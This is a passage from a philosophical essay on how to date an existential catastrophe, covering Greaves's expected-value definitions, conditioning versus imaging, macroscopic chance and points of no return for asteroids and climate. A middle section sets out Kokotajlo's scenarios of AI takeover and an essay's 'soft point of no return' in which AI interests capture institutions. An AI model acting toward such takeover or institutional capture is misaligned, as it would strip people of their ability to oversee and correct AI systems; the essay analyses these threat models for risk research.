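The disagreement also affects dates. Suppose in year 40 of the timeline, everyone permanently gives up developing new technology and chooses a simple, equal life on Earth. Nobody ever builds the surveillance system, and there is no dictatorship. Someone who thinks nearly all the value of the future lies in space would date an existential catastrophe to year 40, while someone who cares most about equality might think humanity was saved that year.

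Even without this change, people could disagree about when the catastrophe happens in the original timeline. A person who values privacy above almost everything else might think that the surveillance technology would ruin any society that had it, whether or not a dictator took over. For her, the free future is worth much less than 100 from year 60 onwards, so the catastrophe could have happened in that year.

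Ord tries to avoid such disputes by leaving "potential" open in his definition. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risks to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what our potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. They also think that abstract definitions can hide researchers' values. Bostrom's explicit commitment to technological maturity at least makes his values easy to see and reject.

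Cremer and Kemp acknowledge a reasonable answer to part of this objection. Almost nobody would want a future such as a nuclear winter, and an event such as an asteroid strike would rule out many plausibly good futures at once. Most people could agree that extinction is bad without agreeing on why. The timeline's dictatorship may be similar. People who value happiness, freedom or equality could all think the takeover in year 100 removed most of what mattered, even if they disagreed about year 60. This answer works less well for a comfortable but stagnant world.

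Another response is to remove values from the definition. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested that a purely descriptive definition might have some advantages, but she doubts it would help much with disagreement. If we defined an existential catastrophe as, say, extinction or a permanent world dictatorship, people could agree on whether and when one had happened but would then disagree about how bad it was. She does not think this is clearly better than agreeing that existential catastrophes are terrible and disagreeing about which events qualify.

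Greaves's own definition relies on a substantial value judgement because it uses extinction as the benchmark. She assumes, for simplicity, that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that people who reject this would need a different benchmark. For example, suppose someone gives so much weight to suffering that they assign humanity's future an expected value of −10 and extinction a value of 0. The right side of the inequality is then negative, so even a small *improvement* in humanity's prospects would count as an existential catastrophe.

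Perhaps the most natural reply to Cremer and Kemp is that the expected-value definition is a template that each person can fill in with their own values to get a date, as long as they say which values they used. Cremer and Kemp themselves ask for assumptions to be stated openly. But this gives several dates, which are hard to combine into one.

Suppose we are evenly divided between two moral views about the decision to give up technology in year 40. On one view, the decision reduces the value of the future from 100 to 1, while on the other the value stays at 100. If we average the numbers, the expected value falls from 100 to 50.5, a loss of 49.5%, just below a threshold of 50%. But the two scales might not be comparable. If each point on the first view's scale represents ten times as much value as a point on the other's, the average falls from 550 to 55, a loss of 90%. Forethought lists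 several ways of putting different moral views on a common scale. One sets the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes equal across the views, and another does the same with the value of some small change, such as stubbing a toe. Philosophers have not agreed on which method is correct, or even on whether such comparisons make sense.

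## When a loss occurs and when it is discovered

People who agree about what every future is worth can still date a catastrophe differently, because expected value also depends on probabilities. The calculations so far used the true chances in the invented timeline, which the public in that timeline does not know. In year 199, people still hope to overthrow a regime that became permanent in year 150. Expected value calculated from their beliefs collapses only in year 200, when they learn that the regime is permanent.

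Greaves examines this problem through a case she calls *Secret Lock-in*. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for the vast majority. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to see the regime fall within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent from the start, and only its inner core knows this. Everyone else might rationally go on hoping for as long as humanity lasts.

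Suppose the public eventually finds out about the takeover. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that people only learned of it later. A definition that gives this date is surprisingly hard to write.

### Why changes in belief give the wrong date

The simplest method is to follow an observer's probabilities over time and date the catastrophe to when the expected value drops. Greaves considers a version that uses *evidential probabilities*. A claim's evidential probability is how likely it is given someone's evidence, or roughly how confident a rational person with that evidence would be, so it varies from person to person. For example, the inner core's evidence makes it nearly certain that the regime is permanent, while the public's does not.

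This method produces false negatives, meaning that it misses some catastrophes altogether. If an asteroid kills everyone without warning, nobody's expectations fall, because nobody survives to revise them. In Secret Lock-in, the public's expectations never collapse if the inner core keeps its secret.

The method also produces false positives. Suppose the regime takes over and the public discovers a century later that it is permanent. The public's expectations collapse at the discovery, so the method counts the discovery as a catastrophe, although it is only evidence of an earlier one. Irrational beliefs would make the problem worse. As Greaves points out, a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone much more pessimistic about humanity's future, but it should not count as an existential catastrophe.

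She therefore stops following beliefs over time. Instead, we can take the probabilities someone has at one moment and work out what they become supposing that a certain event happens, even one that person would never notice. Conditioning and counterfactual imaging are two ways of doing this.

### Conditioning

To condition on an event, we discard every possibility in which the event does not happen and keep the relative weights of the rest. Greaves's Candidate Definition 4.2 uses this operation. An event C is an existential catastrophe, relative to a particular evaluator and time, if

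E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | X)])

V is the value of the future, and p is the evaluator's evidential probabilities at that time. E[V, p] is the expected value of the future under those probabilities, and p(· | C) is those probabilities conditioned on C. X is humanity's immediate but painless extinction, and α is the loss threshold. This is the inequality from the previous section, with conditioning used to calculate the expected values given the event and given extinction.

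Suppose the public thinks there is a 10% probability that the regime is permanent. If a future in which humanity can recover is worth 100 and a locked-in future is worth 0, the expected value of the future is 90. Suppose also that compelling proof of lock-in would appear with a probability of 90% if the lock-in is real and 1% if it is not, and that the proof would not affect the regime's prospects.

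It helps to imagine 1,000 equally likely worlds. The regime is permanent in 100 of them, and the proof appears in 90 of those. In the other 900, humanity can recover, but misleading proof appears in 9. Conditioning on the proof leaves only 99 worlds, and the regime is permanent in 90 of them. The probability of lock-in is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009) ≈ 0.91

and the expected value falls from 90 to about 9.1. That is a loss of 89.9%, so with α at 50%, the discovery is an existential catastrophe. It narrowly misses a threshold of 90%, but only because the proof is slightly unreliable. If misleading proof appeared in 0.1% of the recoverable worlds rather than 1%, the loss would be 98.9%.

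The same thing can happen with evidence of a future catastrophe. Suppose that in year 95 of the timeline, someone leaks a document showing that the takeover is almost certain to succeed. For anyone who had thought the odds were even, the leak would count as an existential catastrophe under Definition 4.2, five years before the takeover.

Greaves thinks we could reasonably accept these results, since they would not lead anyone to waste resources. If the public stopped investigating the regime, bad news would become less likely, but so would good news. The definition may therefore be harmless as a guide to action, but it is much less satisfactory for dating the loss, because the discovery could come centuries later.

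### Counterfactual imaging

Conditioning treats a sign of a bad outcome the same way as a cause of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin that may be biased. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but it doesn't cause the next to land heads.

The best-known example of the difference among philosophers is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it holds the million, so conditioning on your choice favors taking one box. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so if we count only what your choice would cause, you should take both.

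Some philosophers favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem because people who do so end up richer. They can still accept a causal method of dating catastrophes, because the problem concerns what to choose, and determining when humanity lost its future doesn't involve a choice.

Counterfactual imaging is the causal alternative to conditioning. Conditioning discards the worlds in which an event does not happen, while imaging moves their probability to worlds in which it does. In symbols, if we image on an event A, the new probability of a world w is

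p_A(w) = Σ p(v) × Q_A(v, w)

where the sum runs over all worlds v. Q_A(v, w) is the share of v's probability that moves to w. If A already happens in v, all of v's probability stays there. If not, Greaves divides it according to the chance that each world would have come about if A had happened.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that such a formula means little until we specify the shares. For example, if we moved the probability to the A-worlds in proportion to their existing probabilities, imaging would give the same answer as conditioning. Greaves's version avoids this by excluding "backtracking", which is reasoning from a supposed event to what must have happened earlier to produce it. Inferring from the proof's appearance that the regime would probably be permanent is backtracking, since the proof does not make the regime permanent. When we move probability from a world without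 proof to one with proof, we have to leave the regime as it was.

The table applies both methods to the 1,000 worlds.

| | Before | Conditioning on the proof | Imaging on the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent regime, proof | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Permanent regime, no proof | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery possible, proof | 9 | 9 | 900 |
| Recovery possible, no proof | 891 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | 90 | 9.1 | 90 |

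After imaging, the regime is still permanent in only 100 of the 1,000 worlds, so the expected value stays at 90. In the other 900, the proof is misleading. Imaging measures how much difference the proof makes to humanity's future, which in this example is none. What to believe after seeing the proof is a separate question, and anyone who actually saw it ought to believe it.

Greaves's Candidate Definition 4.3 is the same as 4.2 except that it uses imaging:

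E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Under this definition, the lock-in counts as a catastrophe but the discovery does not. If we image on the regime becoming permanent, all 900 recoverable worlds turn into locked-in ones and the expected value falls from 90 to 0, even though the public would not notice.

We have to describe the discovery as the appearance of compelling evidence that the regime is permanent, evidence that could in principle be misleading. Nobody can "learn" that the regime is permanent unless it is, so imaging on the public's *learning* this would also assume the lock-in.

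### Old catastrophes

Both definitions have trouble with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. Greaves imagines that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and that people have known this ever since. In 2023, someone asks whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so conditioning or imaging on it leaves expected value unchanged. Both definitions therefore seem to imply that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe.

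One reply is that an event is a catastrophe relative to a time. The takeover is not a catastrophe relative to 2023. But when we ask whether it *was* one, we should use the evidence people had before it happened or became certain to happen, and on that evidence the loss is enormous.

Greaves also points out that philosophers of science face a very similar difficulty, the "problem of old evidence". On the Bayesian view, evidence E supports a theory T if learning E raises the probability of T. By Bayes' theorem,

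p(T | E) = p(T) × p(E | T) / p(E)

If scientists already know some evidence E, then p(E) and p(E | T) are both 1, and E does not change the probability of a theory T. But astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, and when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it, this strongly supported his theory. Greaves argues that there must be an adequate solution to this problem of old evidence, and that a similar solution should work for old catastrophes, even if we do not yet know what it is.

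This is only partly reassuring, because the proposed solutions have problems that would carry over. Sprenger's *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014) discusses the philosopher Colin Howson's suggestion that we remove the old evidence from what we know and ask how much we would learn from it now. But the evidence is entangled with the rest of our knowledge. Someone in 2023 who tried to forget the takeover would still know about thirteen years of decrees, prisons and failed rebellions, all of which imply it.

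We could instead use what people believed just before they learned the evidence. But as Sprenger notes, their belief may have grown gradually, so that there was no such time. This is a problem for Greaves's reply about 2010. If the takeover followed ten years of worsening news, expectations the day before might already have been so low that the takeover barely reduced them. To find a large loss, we would have to measure from an earlier year, and the definition does not specify which.

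### Macroscopic chances

A different approach uses objective chances instead of evidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, whatever anyone believes. Similarly, the chance that the regime in Secret Lock-in will last forever could be close to 100% from the day it takes power, even though the public thinks it is 10%.

Unlike beliefs, chances fall when the loss happens, so we can follow them over time. Under Candidate Definition 4.4, an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t1 and a later time t2 if

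E[V, p_t1] − E[V, p_t2] > α × (E[V, p_t1] − E[V, p_t1,X])

where p_t1 and p_t2 are the chances at the two times, and p_t1,X is the result of imaging the earlier chances on immediate extinction. This gives the result Greaves wants in Secret Lock-in. The takeover lowers the chance of recovery to almost nothing, and the discovery cannot lower it any further. There is no special problem about old catastrophes either, because the chances in 2009 and 2011 are the same facts however much people know in 2023.

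Definition 4.4 dates the loss to an interval rather than an event. In the timeline, expected value falls from 50.5 to 1 between years 99 and 101, so a catastrophe occurs in that interval. One also occurs between years 50 and 2000, but that interval is too long to be very helpful. To get a useful date, we need the shortest interval that qualifies.

Sometimes that interval contains several events, none of which would qualify alone. With α at 45%, neither the surveillance technology in year 60 nor the opponents' defeat in year 90 lowers expected value enough. But expected value falls from 100 to 50.5 between years 59 and 91, so by the definition a catastrophe occurs during those 32 years. A badly chosen interval can also hide a catastrophe. If rebels overthrow the regime in year 130, expected value is higher in year 131 than in year 99, so comparing those two years shows no loss.

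### Chance in a deterministic world

The date of a loss depends on what these chances are. The chances in fundamental physics are the obvious candidates, but may not be able to date a loss, because the fundamental laws may be deterministic. If they are, the laws and the complete state of the world at one time together fix everything that happens later, so the actual future has a chance of 100% at every moment.

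This would leave the catastrophe without a date. If the timeline ends in a permanent dictatorship, the physical chance of that ending was already 100% in year 1. The expected value of the future was therefore 0 in year 1 and still 0 in year 99, so it never fell.

Some philosophers, including Schaffer in *Deterministic Chance?*, think that the only possible chances in a deterministic world are 0 and 1. Part of Schaffer's argument relies on the connection between chance and rational belief. If you know that an event has a 50% chance, you should normally be 50% confident that it will happen. But someone who knew the laws and the whole past of a deterministic world could work out whether the event would happen, and so should be certain either way. So its chance cannot have been 50%. Schaffer also thinks that an event with some chance of happening must be possible given the actual past and laws,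 and in a deterministic world only what actually happens is possible given these.

Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, replies that chances belong to levels of description. If we cross two pea plants that each carry one dominant and one recessive gene for both shape and color, Mendel's laws give a 25% chance that an offspring will have two matching genes for each trait. Biologists can use this figure without knowing whether physics is deterministic. At the level of physics, the chance of the same outcome might be 0 or 1, but Glynn sees no contradiction because the two chances belong to different levels.

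Greaves makes a similar point about politics. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The crisis was clearly dangerous in some sense, but if the only chances were those of a deterministic physics, the chance of war was zero throughout, since no war happened. She suggests using what she calls macrotheoretical, or macroscopic, chances, which belong to our ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world.

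One could object that these are not chances, and that Kennedy's estimate simply reflected his ignorance of the details. List and Pivato answer this objection in *Emergent Chance* (2015) with a model in which a system passes through a series of states. The system is deterministic if its history up to any time can continue in only one way. A higher-level description groups many detailed states together, and its histories can branch even when the detailed histories do not.

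For example, many arrangements of atoms could produce the same political situation in year 99 of the timeline. Each arrangement has only one possible future, but some lead to a takeover and others do not, so the political situation has two possible futures. Even an observer who knew every political fact would not know whether the takeover would succeed.

List and Pivato conclude that we can distinguish chance from ignorance separately at each level. In the examples, the public's 10% probability of lock-in reflects ignorance even at the level of politics and technology, because the inner core knows facts at that level that settle the matter. The 1% probability of overthrow in year 100 reflects chance at that level, because no fact about politics or technology in that year settles whether the regime will fall.

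### Which level of description

Greaves's main worry about macroscopic chances is that they can be defined at many levels, including those of chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences. The choice of level can change the date of the catastrophe. The regime in Secret Lock-in might have a fair chance of collapsing if we describe it only as a dictatorship, since other dictatorships have collapsed, but it has almost no chance if we include its AI technology in the description.

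Glynn argues that separate sciences do not always describe separate levels. An adequate explanation of climate change needs both geology and human industry, so the sciences that study them each describe part of a single level. Likewise, a political description of the regime that leaves out its technology is just an incomplete description of the same level.

But some levels of description are finer than others. Suppose the takeover in year 100 depends on whether one general joins it. Given only the political facts in year 99, he might go either way. A complete description of his brain might show that he is almost certain to join. At that level, most of the loss has happened by year 99, and a still more detailed description might move it back to year 98. If physics is deterministic, then under a detailed enough description there is no time at which the loss occurs.

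Greaves sees several possible responses. One level may be privileged for this purpose, though someone would have to explain why. An existential catastrophe may always be relative to a level, in which case we should say which one we mean. Or we could abandon macroscopic chances and return to evidential probabilities. She finds it "somewhat unclear" which approach is better but leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging, because choosing a level seems an unhelpful complication. She accepts that people who mind this complication less, or who worry more about old catastrophes, might reasonably prefer macroscopic chances.

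Greaves's own definition has a similar complication. It is relative to an evaluator and a time, and she does not settle who the evaluator is, though it could be the speaker or perhaps humanity as a whole. Evidential probabilities have a clear advantage for people making decisions, because nobody can act on chances they cannot know. But for a historian dating the loss, it seems easier to agree on a level of description than on whose ignorance should count.

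### Years 100 and 200

The difference matters most if people in the timeline are too optimistic. Suppose that in year 99, they correctly believe there is a 50% chance of a takeover, but wrongly believe that humanity would then have a 90% chance of overthrowing the regime. They continue to believe the 90% figure until year 200, when they get proof as reliable as that in the earlier example. The table shows how much expected value falls at each step.

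| Method | Year 100: takeover | Year 150: last chance disappears | Year 200: discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the public's beliefs | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| Conditioning, public's evidence | 5% | 100% | 90% |
| Imaging, public's evidence | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Macroscopic chances | 98% | 100% | Nothing left to lose |

Imaging and macroscopic chances both rule out year 200, but they give different answers about year 100. If we use imaging with the public's evidence, the takeover is a setback that humanity will probably reverse, and the catastrophe comes in year 150, when nobody notices anything. A well-informed observer who used imaging in year 99 would get a loss of 98% from the takeover. The public could get nearly the same result by imaging on a fuller description of the event, such as "a takeover by a regime that will almost certainly never fall". With macroscopic chances, the takeover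 counts as an existential catastrophe whatever the public believes and however we describe it.

A discovery can still be a catastrophe if it does damage of its own. Suppose that in year 120, while overthrow is still possible, the regime forges proof that it is permanent. The resisters believe it and disband, which ends any chance of overthrow. On either method, humanity then loses the last of its potential in year 120 rather than year 150.

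## The point at which it is too late to act

The resisters in the last example lose their chance because they stop trying, but people who keep trying can also run out of time. The *point of no return* is the time after which a group can no longer significantly lower the chance of the bad outcome with the means it has. It can come years before the disaster, and at different times for different groups.

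### Ord on the time of action

On the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#72*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained his estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of losing its potential this century. The figure includes later disasters that become impossible to prevent this century, because he thinks "we should focus on the time of action" rather than the time of the disaster.

Ord's clearest example is an asteroid heading for the Earth. The critical time is the last moment when people could launch a mission to deflect it, or could start storing enough food to survive the impact. Ord says that, by his definition, the existential catastrophe happens at that moment because humanity loses its potential, even though nobody has died.

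Climate change is the main case in Toby Ord's estimates where this matters. In a passage of *The Precipice* that Convergence Analysis quotes, he explains that his central concern is that people now could all but guarantee a disaster for their descendants, rather than that a hotter climate will end humanity this century. He puts the existential risk from climate change at one in a thousand over the next hundred years. A forecaster who counted only the collapses that occur in that time would presumably give a lower figure.

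The difference can be large. Suppose that in each of the 75 years before 2100 there is a 0.2% chance of passing the point of no return for some disaster, and that the disaster follows after a fixed delay. The chance of passing the point of no return by 2100 is

1 − 0.998⁷⁵ ≈ 13.9%

If the delay is 50 years, the disaster strikes before 2100 only if humanity passes the point of no return in the first 25 years, and the chance of that is about 4.9%. If the delay is a century, the chance of disaster before 2100 is zero. So three forecasters who publish a "risk by 2100" of 14%, 5% and 0% might be thinking of the same danger and disagree only about the delay, or the first might be following Ord's rule.

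Ord's rule can also lower a forecast. If humanity passed the point of no return in 1990 for a disaster that will strike in 2080, then under the rule the catastrophe happened in 1990, and a forecast for the next hundred years leaves it out. This makes some sense if the forecast is meant to show where effort could still help.

Ord's 10% estimate for artificial intelligence is similarly the chance of losing control, whenever any deaths might follow. It combines about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity would then fail to stay in charge of its future.

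But a point of no return is not always the date of a catastrophe. Ord's asteroid is certain to hit unless someone deflects it. Suppose instead that it has a 50% chance of missing. After the last launch date nobody can improve those odds, but if the asteroid then misses, it would be odd to say that an existential catastrophe had happened. The last launch date is the date of the loss only if the impact is then almost certain.

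The loss can also come before the last launch date. If no government was ever going to pay for a mission, the expected value of the future was already low while the rocket was ready to launch. Humanity still had potential at that point but was failing to use it.

### Kokotajlo on AI takeover

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar argument in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020). He noticed that people often choose careers by asking when AI might take over. If they expect it in ten years, a plan that takes fifteen years to produce results looks useless. He thinks this reasoning is right but uses the wrong date. "Takeover" usually means that AI systems are firmly in political control of the world, but the date that matters to someone who wants to prevent this is when people like them lose the ability to make much difference. That might happen years before anyone deploys a superhuman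 AI.

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI agent but has not released it. Nobody knows how to make such a system share human goals, and other developers are about to build their own. There is too little time to persuade them of the danger, and the only way to resist their systems would be to release an equally dangerous one. AI might still take years to conquer the world, but people could no longer prevent it.

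In another example, no single system is very powerful. Many limited AIs spread through the economy and gradually speed up progress, while safety research falls behind. By the time people want to slow down, so many others are making money from AI that the political opposition to slowing down is too strong. They wish they had done more research, or built a political movement, when there was less resistance.

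In his other example, AI is good at little except persuasion. Political factions with more money and data use it to dominate public debate, and nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the danger seriously. Alternatively, the people who worry about AI might fall out with each other or become worse at working out what is true.

Nobody has died in any of these examples, and in the persuasion example the AI is still fairly weak. Someone who watched only for more capable systems would miss the last chance to act.

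### The falling ball

A reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that it treats the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it depends on what people can do to intervene. The reader's example was a falling ball. To put numbers on it, suppose a one-kilogram ball is dropped from 44 metres and hits the ground after about three seconds. By the reader's argument, when it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what people can do in those three seconds.

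We can't say when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball until we know how people might stop it. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second it falls. A net that breaks above 9.8 kg·m/s has to catch the ball within one second of the drop, while a net twice as strong can catch it up to two seconds after the drop. A net three times as strong can catch it at any point before it hits the ground. The point of no return therefore depends on the net's strength, so we can't calculate it first and then use it to choose a net.

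Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group of people who have some influence now and could lose most of it. He never meant that the date was independent of the people asking, and he thought most readers would understand this without a longer explanation.

The same reader also objected that influence over something as complicated as AI probably declines continuously, so no single day marks the loss. On a pessimistic view, humanity lost some of its chances whenever a new company joined the race, and some long before that, whenever a great scientist happened to work on something else. Kokotajlo had allowed in the post that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago, but the reader thought gradual loss was the normal case and deserved more than a brief caveat.

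Kokotajlo also replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have *now*. The point of no return is when most of that influence disappears, however much they had five years ago, so by definition it cannot already have passed.

This is sensible for people making plans, since they can use only the influence they still have. But it makes the date depend on when they are planning. In the timeline, the opponents in year 80 would put their point of no return at year 90. Anyone still resisting in year 120 has only a 1% chance of success to lose, and would put it at year 150. Both are right about their own deadlines, so neither deadline can be *the* date of the catastrophe.

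### "Could not" and "will not"

People who say it is too late to prevent a disaster may mean that nobody *could* prevent it, as with a large asteroid an hour before impact. Or they may mean only that nobody *will* prevent it, as in Kokotajlo's example of an economy that makes too much money from AI to slow down. Governments in that example could still shut the systems off. The people worried about AI could not, so it is too late for them, but it would not be too late for a president who agreed with them.

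Sometimes people are physically able to prevent a disaster but do not know how. Suppose a six-digit code will disarm a bomb, nobody knows the code, and each attempt takes five seconds. With ten minutes left, anyone in the room is physically able to type the right code, but there is time to try only 120 of the million possible codes, so the chance of success is 0.012%. Similarly, a programmer is always physically able to type the source code for a safe superhuman AI. If we counted this as an available plan, it would never be too late to act as long as someone could still use a computer.

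It is more controversial whether a point of no return can have passed when people could still act but nobody will. The essay *AI timelines and points of no return* introduces a "Soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn AI systems off but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". According to the essay, this is about as hard to reverse as losing the physical ability, and will probably come first.

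A critic answered that political will can change, so a country with none today could have plenty in a few years. AI might destroy so many jobs that voters elect a government that opposes it, or China's leader might decide that superhuman AI has to be stopped and threaten war over it. The author replied that the term was meant for a more extreme situation, in which AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern remains.

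The reply helps because it replaces a prediction about what people will choose with a claim about what they can choose. A parliament that votes against a ban this year can vote for one next year, but it may have no realistic way to change its mind if its members all depend on the AI companies for money, information and votes. However, the two cases might look much the same from outside.

Climate economics offers an example of how the will to act could disappear for good. TranSpread's *Delayed Climate Mitigation Could Trigger a Socioeconomic Tipping Point* (2025) describes a study of the "social cost of carbon", an estimate of the harm done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide, which governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing it. In the study's model, this cost rises at first as the planet warms, but falls sharply once the damage passes a critical level. The incentive to switch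 to renewable energy then weakens as the danger grows, which could push warming far beyond the targets. People in the model are still physically able to act, but the harm they have already suffered makes them less and less likely to do so.

### An exact criterion

To give a definite date, we have to specify a group G, the means M that it can use, and a probability of safety p that we would accept. Let V(t) be the highest probability of safety that G could achieve with any plan that starts at time t and uses only M. Then

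point of no return = the last time t at which V(t) ≥ p

It is the last time at which G, using M, has a plan that makes the probability of safety at least p.

A plan is "open" to G only if G could find it and carry it out with the knowledge it has or could get in time. This excludes typing the right code by luck. "Try as many codes as possible" is an open plan, with a 0.012% chance of success.

The definition refers to the *last* time because V can rise as well as fall. People usually have fewer options as a danger approaches, but they also understand it better. A research group might have no plan worth trying this year and a good one in three years, after a discovery. That group would not have passed the point of no return this year.

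V measures the best G could achieve, not what will probably happen, and Ord's figures show how much the two can differ. He estimates the risk this century at one in six. He thinks it would be about one in three if humanity went on mostly ignoring it, but he expects people to respond as the dangers become more obvious. He also thinks that if humanity made a serious effort, it could remove nearly all of the risk. On these numbers, the chance of safety is about 83%, but V for humanity as a whole is close to 100%.

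However, safety may be fairly likely whatever G does. If an asteroid has a 50% chance of missing and p is 40%, V(t) stays above p until the outcome is settled, even if G has no rocket and no influence. To find when G's influence ends, we have to compare V(t) with the chance of safety if G does nothing. G has passed its point of no return in the sense that matters to Kokotajlo when the difference between the two becomes insignificant, which requires choosing what counts as significant.

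The general mathematics behind such questions is viability theory, developed by the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. It studies how to keep a partly controllable system within certain limits. The "viability kernel" is the set of all states from which at least one way of controlling the system keeps it within those limits from then on. For example, a car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall, it is inside the kernel. If it is 20 metres away, it is still undamaged, but no driver can stop it in time. The point of no return is the moment when the car leaves the kernel, and better brakes would make the kernel larger. Versions of the theory that include chance require only that the system can be kept within the limits with at least probability p.

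### Deflecting an asteroid

An asteroid is a good test because the physics is simple. A small push along its direction of travel changes how long it takes to orbit the sun, so it arrives at the meeting place with the Earth a little early or late. Over time, the asteroid ends up about three times as far from its original position as the push alone would carry it. If it is heading for the centre of the Earth, it has to shift by at least the Earth's radius, which is about 6,400 kilometres. A push that changes the speed by Δv, made t seconds before impact, therefore has to satisfy

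3 × Δv × t ≥ 6,400 km

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so with one year's warning Δv has to be roughly 7 cm/s. With more warning, the required Δv is 7 cm/s divided by the number of years.

If a space agency can change the asteroid's speed by only 1 cm/s, it has to do so at least about 7 years before impact. If it can manage 2 cm/s, it can wait until about 3.5 years before. The agency has to start work earlier than that, because it needs time to build the spacecraft and fly it to the asteroid. If this takes three years, the agency with the weaker push has to start about 10 years before impact.

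The date also depends on how high a chance of safety is required. Suppose each mission has a 70% chance of working, and the agency needs three years after a failure to try again. If a 70% chance of safety is enough, it can plan for a single push 7 years before impact. If it wants 90%, it needs time for a second attempt, which raises the chance that at least one works to 1 − 0.3² = 91%. The first push then has to come 10 years before impact, and the decision 13 years before.

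The point of no return also depends on what we mean by safety. If the aim is to prevent extinction rather than the impact, storing food could also work, as Ord suggests. If that takes five years and at least five remain before impact, an agency that can no longer deflect the asteroid has not yet reached the point of no return for human survival.

The size of the asteroid matters even more. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one that is 1 kilometre across. The push that changed the small asteroid's speed by 1 cm/s would change the large one's by a thousandth of that, and would have to come 7,000 years before impact. According to Ord, none of the proposed methods would work on asteroids large enough to threaten extinction. A group with only those methods could never have prevented an impact by one of the largest asteroids within the next few centuries, so the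 impact would have no point of no return. Astronomers think they have found all four asteroids of that size that come near the Earth, and none will hit us in the next hundred years. Comets leave less time to act, because they are harder to detect and come straight in from the outer solar system.

### A deadline for climate action

Climate researchers have used much the same definition of a point of no return. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) calculated the latest year the world could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

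They first needed a model that was simple enough to run many thousands of times. They took simulations from dozens of large climate models, treated each one as an equally likely way that the climate might respond, and built a small model with random variation that reproduced the average and the spread. They then fed it different histories of emissions. Leaving aside technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, emissions in year t are

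E(t) = E₀ × e^(0.01t) × (1 − a) × (1 − m)

E₀ is the starting level of emissions, and the exponential term makes emissions grow by 1% a year if nobody acts. The share of energy from renewable sources, m, starts at 14%, and a is the share of the remaining emissions that people capture and store. Once action starts, m and a both rise by a fixed number of percentage points a year until emissions reach zero.

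Here, G is the whole world, M is how fast it can change its energy supply, and p is the probability of staying below the limit. The table gives the resulting deadlines.

| Yearly rise in renewables | Limit in 2100 | p = 50% | p = 67% | p = 90% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.5 °C | 2022 | 2018 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 points | 2 °C | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 5 points | 1.5 °C | 2032 | 2027 | 2020 | 2016 |
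| 5 points | 2 °C | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| All at once | 1.5 °C | 2038 | 2034 | 2026 | 2022 |
| All at once | 2 °C | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

The paper's main result is a 2035 deadline, which assumes a limit of 2 °C, a 67% probability of staying within it and a yearly rise of 2 percentage points. Requiring a 95% probability moves the deadline to 2022. If the world can manage 5 points a year, the 2035 deadline becomes 2045. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century adds another six to ten years.

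The last two rows describe a world that stops all emissions overnight, which Aengenheyster and colleagues include as the physical limit. For 2 °C and 67%, that deadline is 2051, 16 years after the deadline for a rise of 2 points a year. During those 16 years, people could still meet the target. But even 2 points a year would be a great acceleration, since the renewable share had risen by less than half a point over the whole decade before 2015.

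The chance of staying below a given level of warming falls gradually as action is delayed. If the world starts the 2-point policy in 2040 instead of 2035, the chance of staying below 2 °C falls from 67% to 47%, or about four points for each year of delay. Each deadline is the date when the chance drops below a level that someone has chosen. The deadline also depends on the baseline. Measuring warming from the 18th century instead of the late 19th adds 0.13 °C to the warming so far and moves the deadline for 1.5 °C from 2022 to 2016.

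Eight years later, several of the dates have arrived. In this model, raising the renewable share by 2 points a year from 2018 would have given the world a 67% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Emissions would have fallen by roughly 3% in the first year and faster after that. Instead, they rebounded after the COVID-19 pandemic, and by the end of 2025, according to TranSpread, warming was approaching 1.5 °C. The deadline for the same policy to give a 95% chance of staying below 2 °C passed in 2022, and the deadline for a 90% chance is this year. But the world has until next year to start raising the share by 5 points a year and keep a 67% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Whether it is too late for that target therefore depends on whether a 5-point annual rise is politically and industrially feasible.

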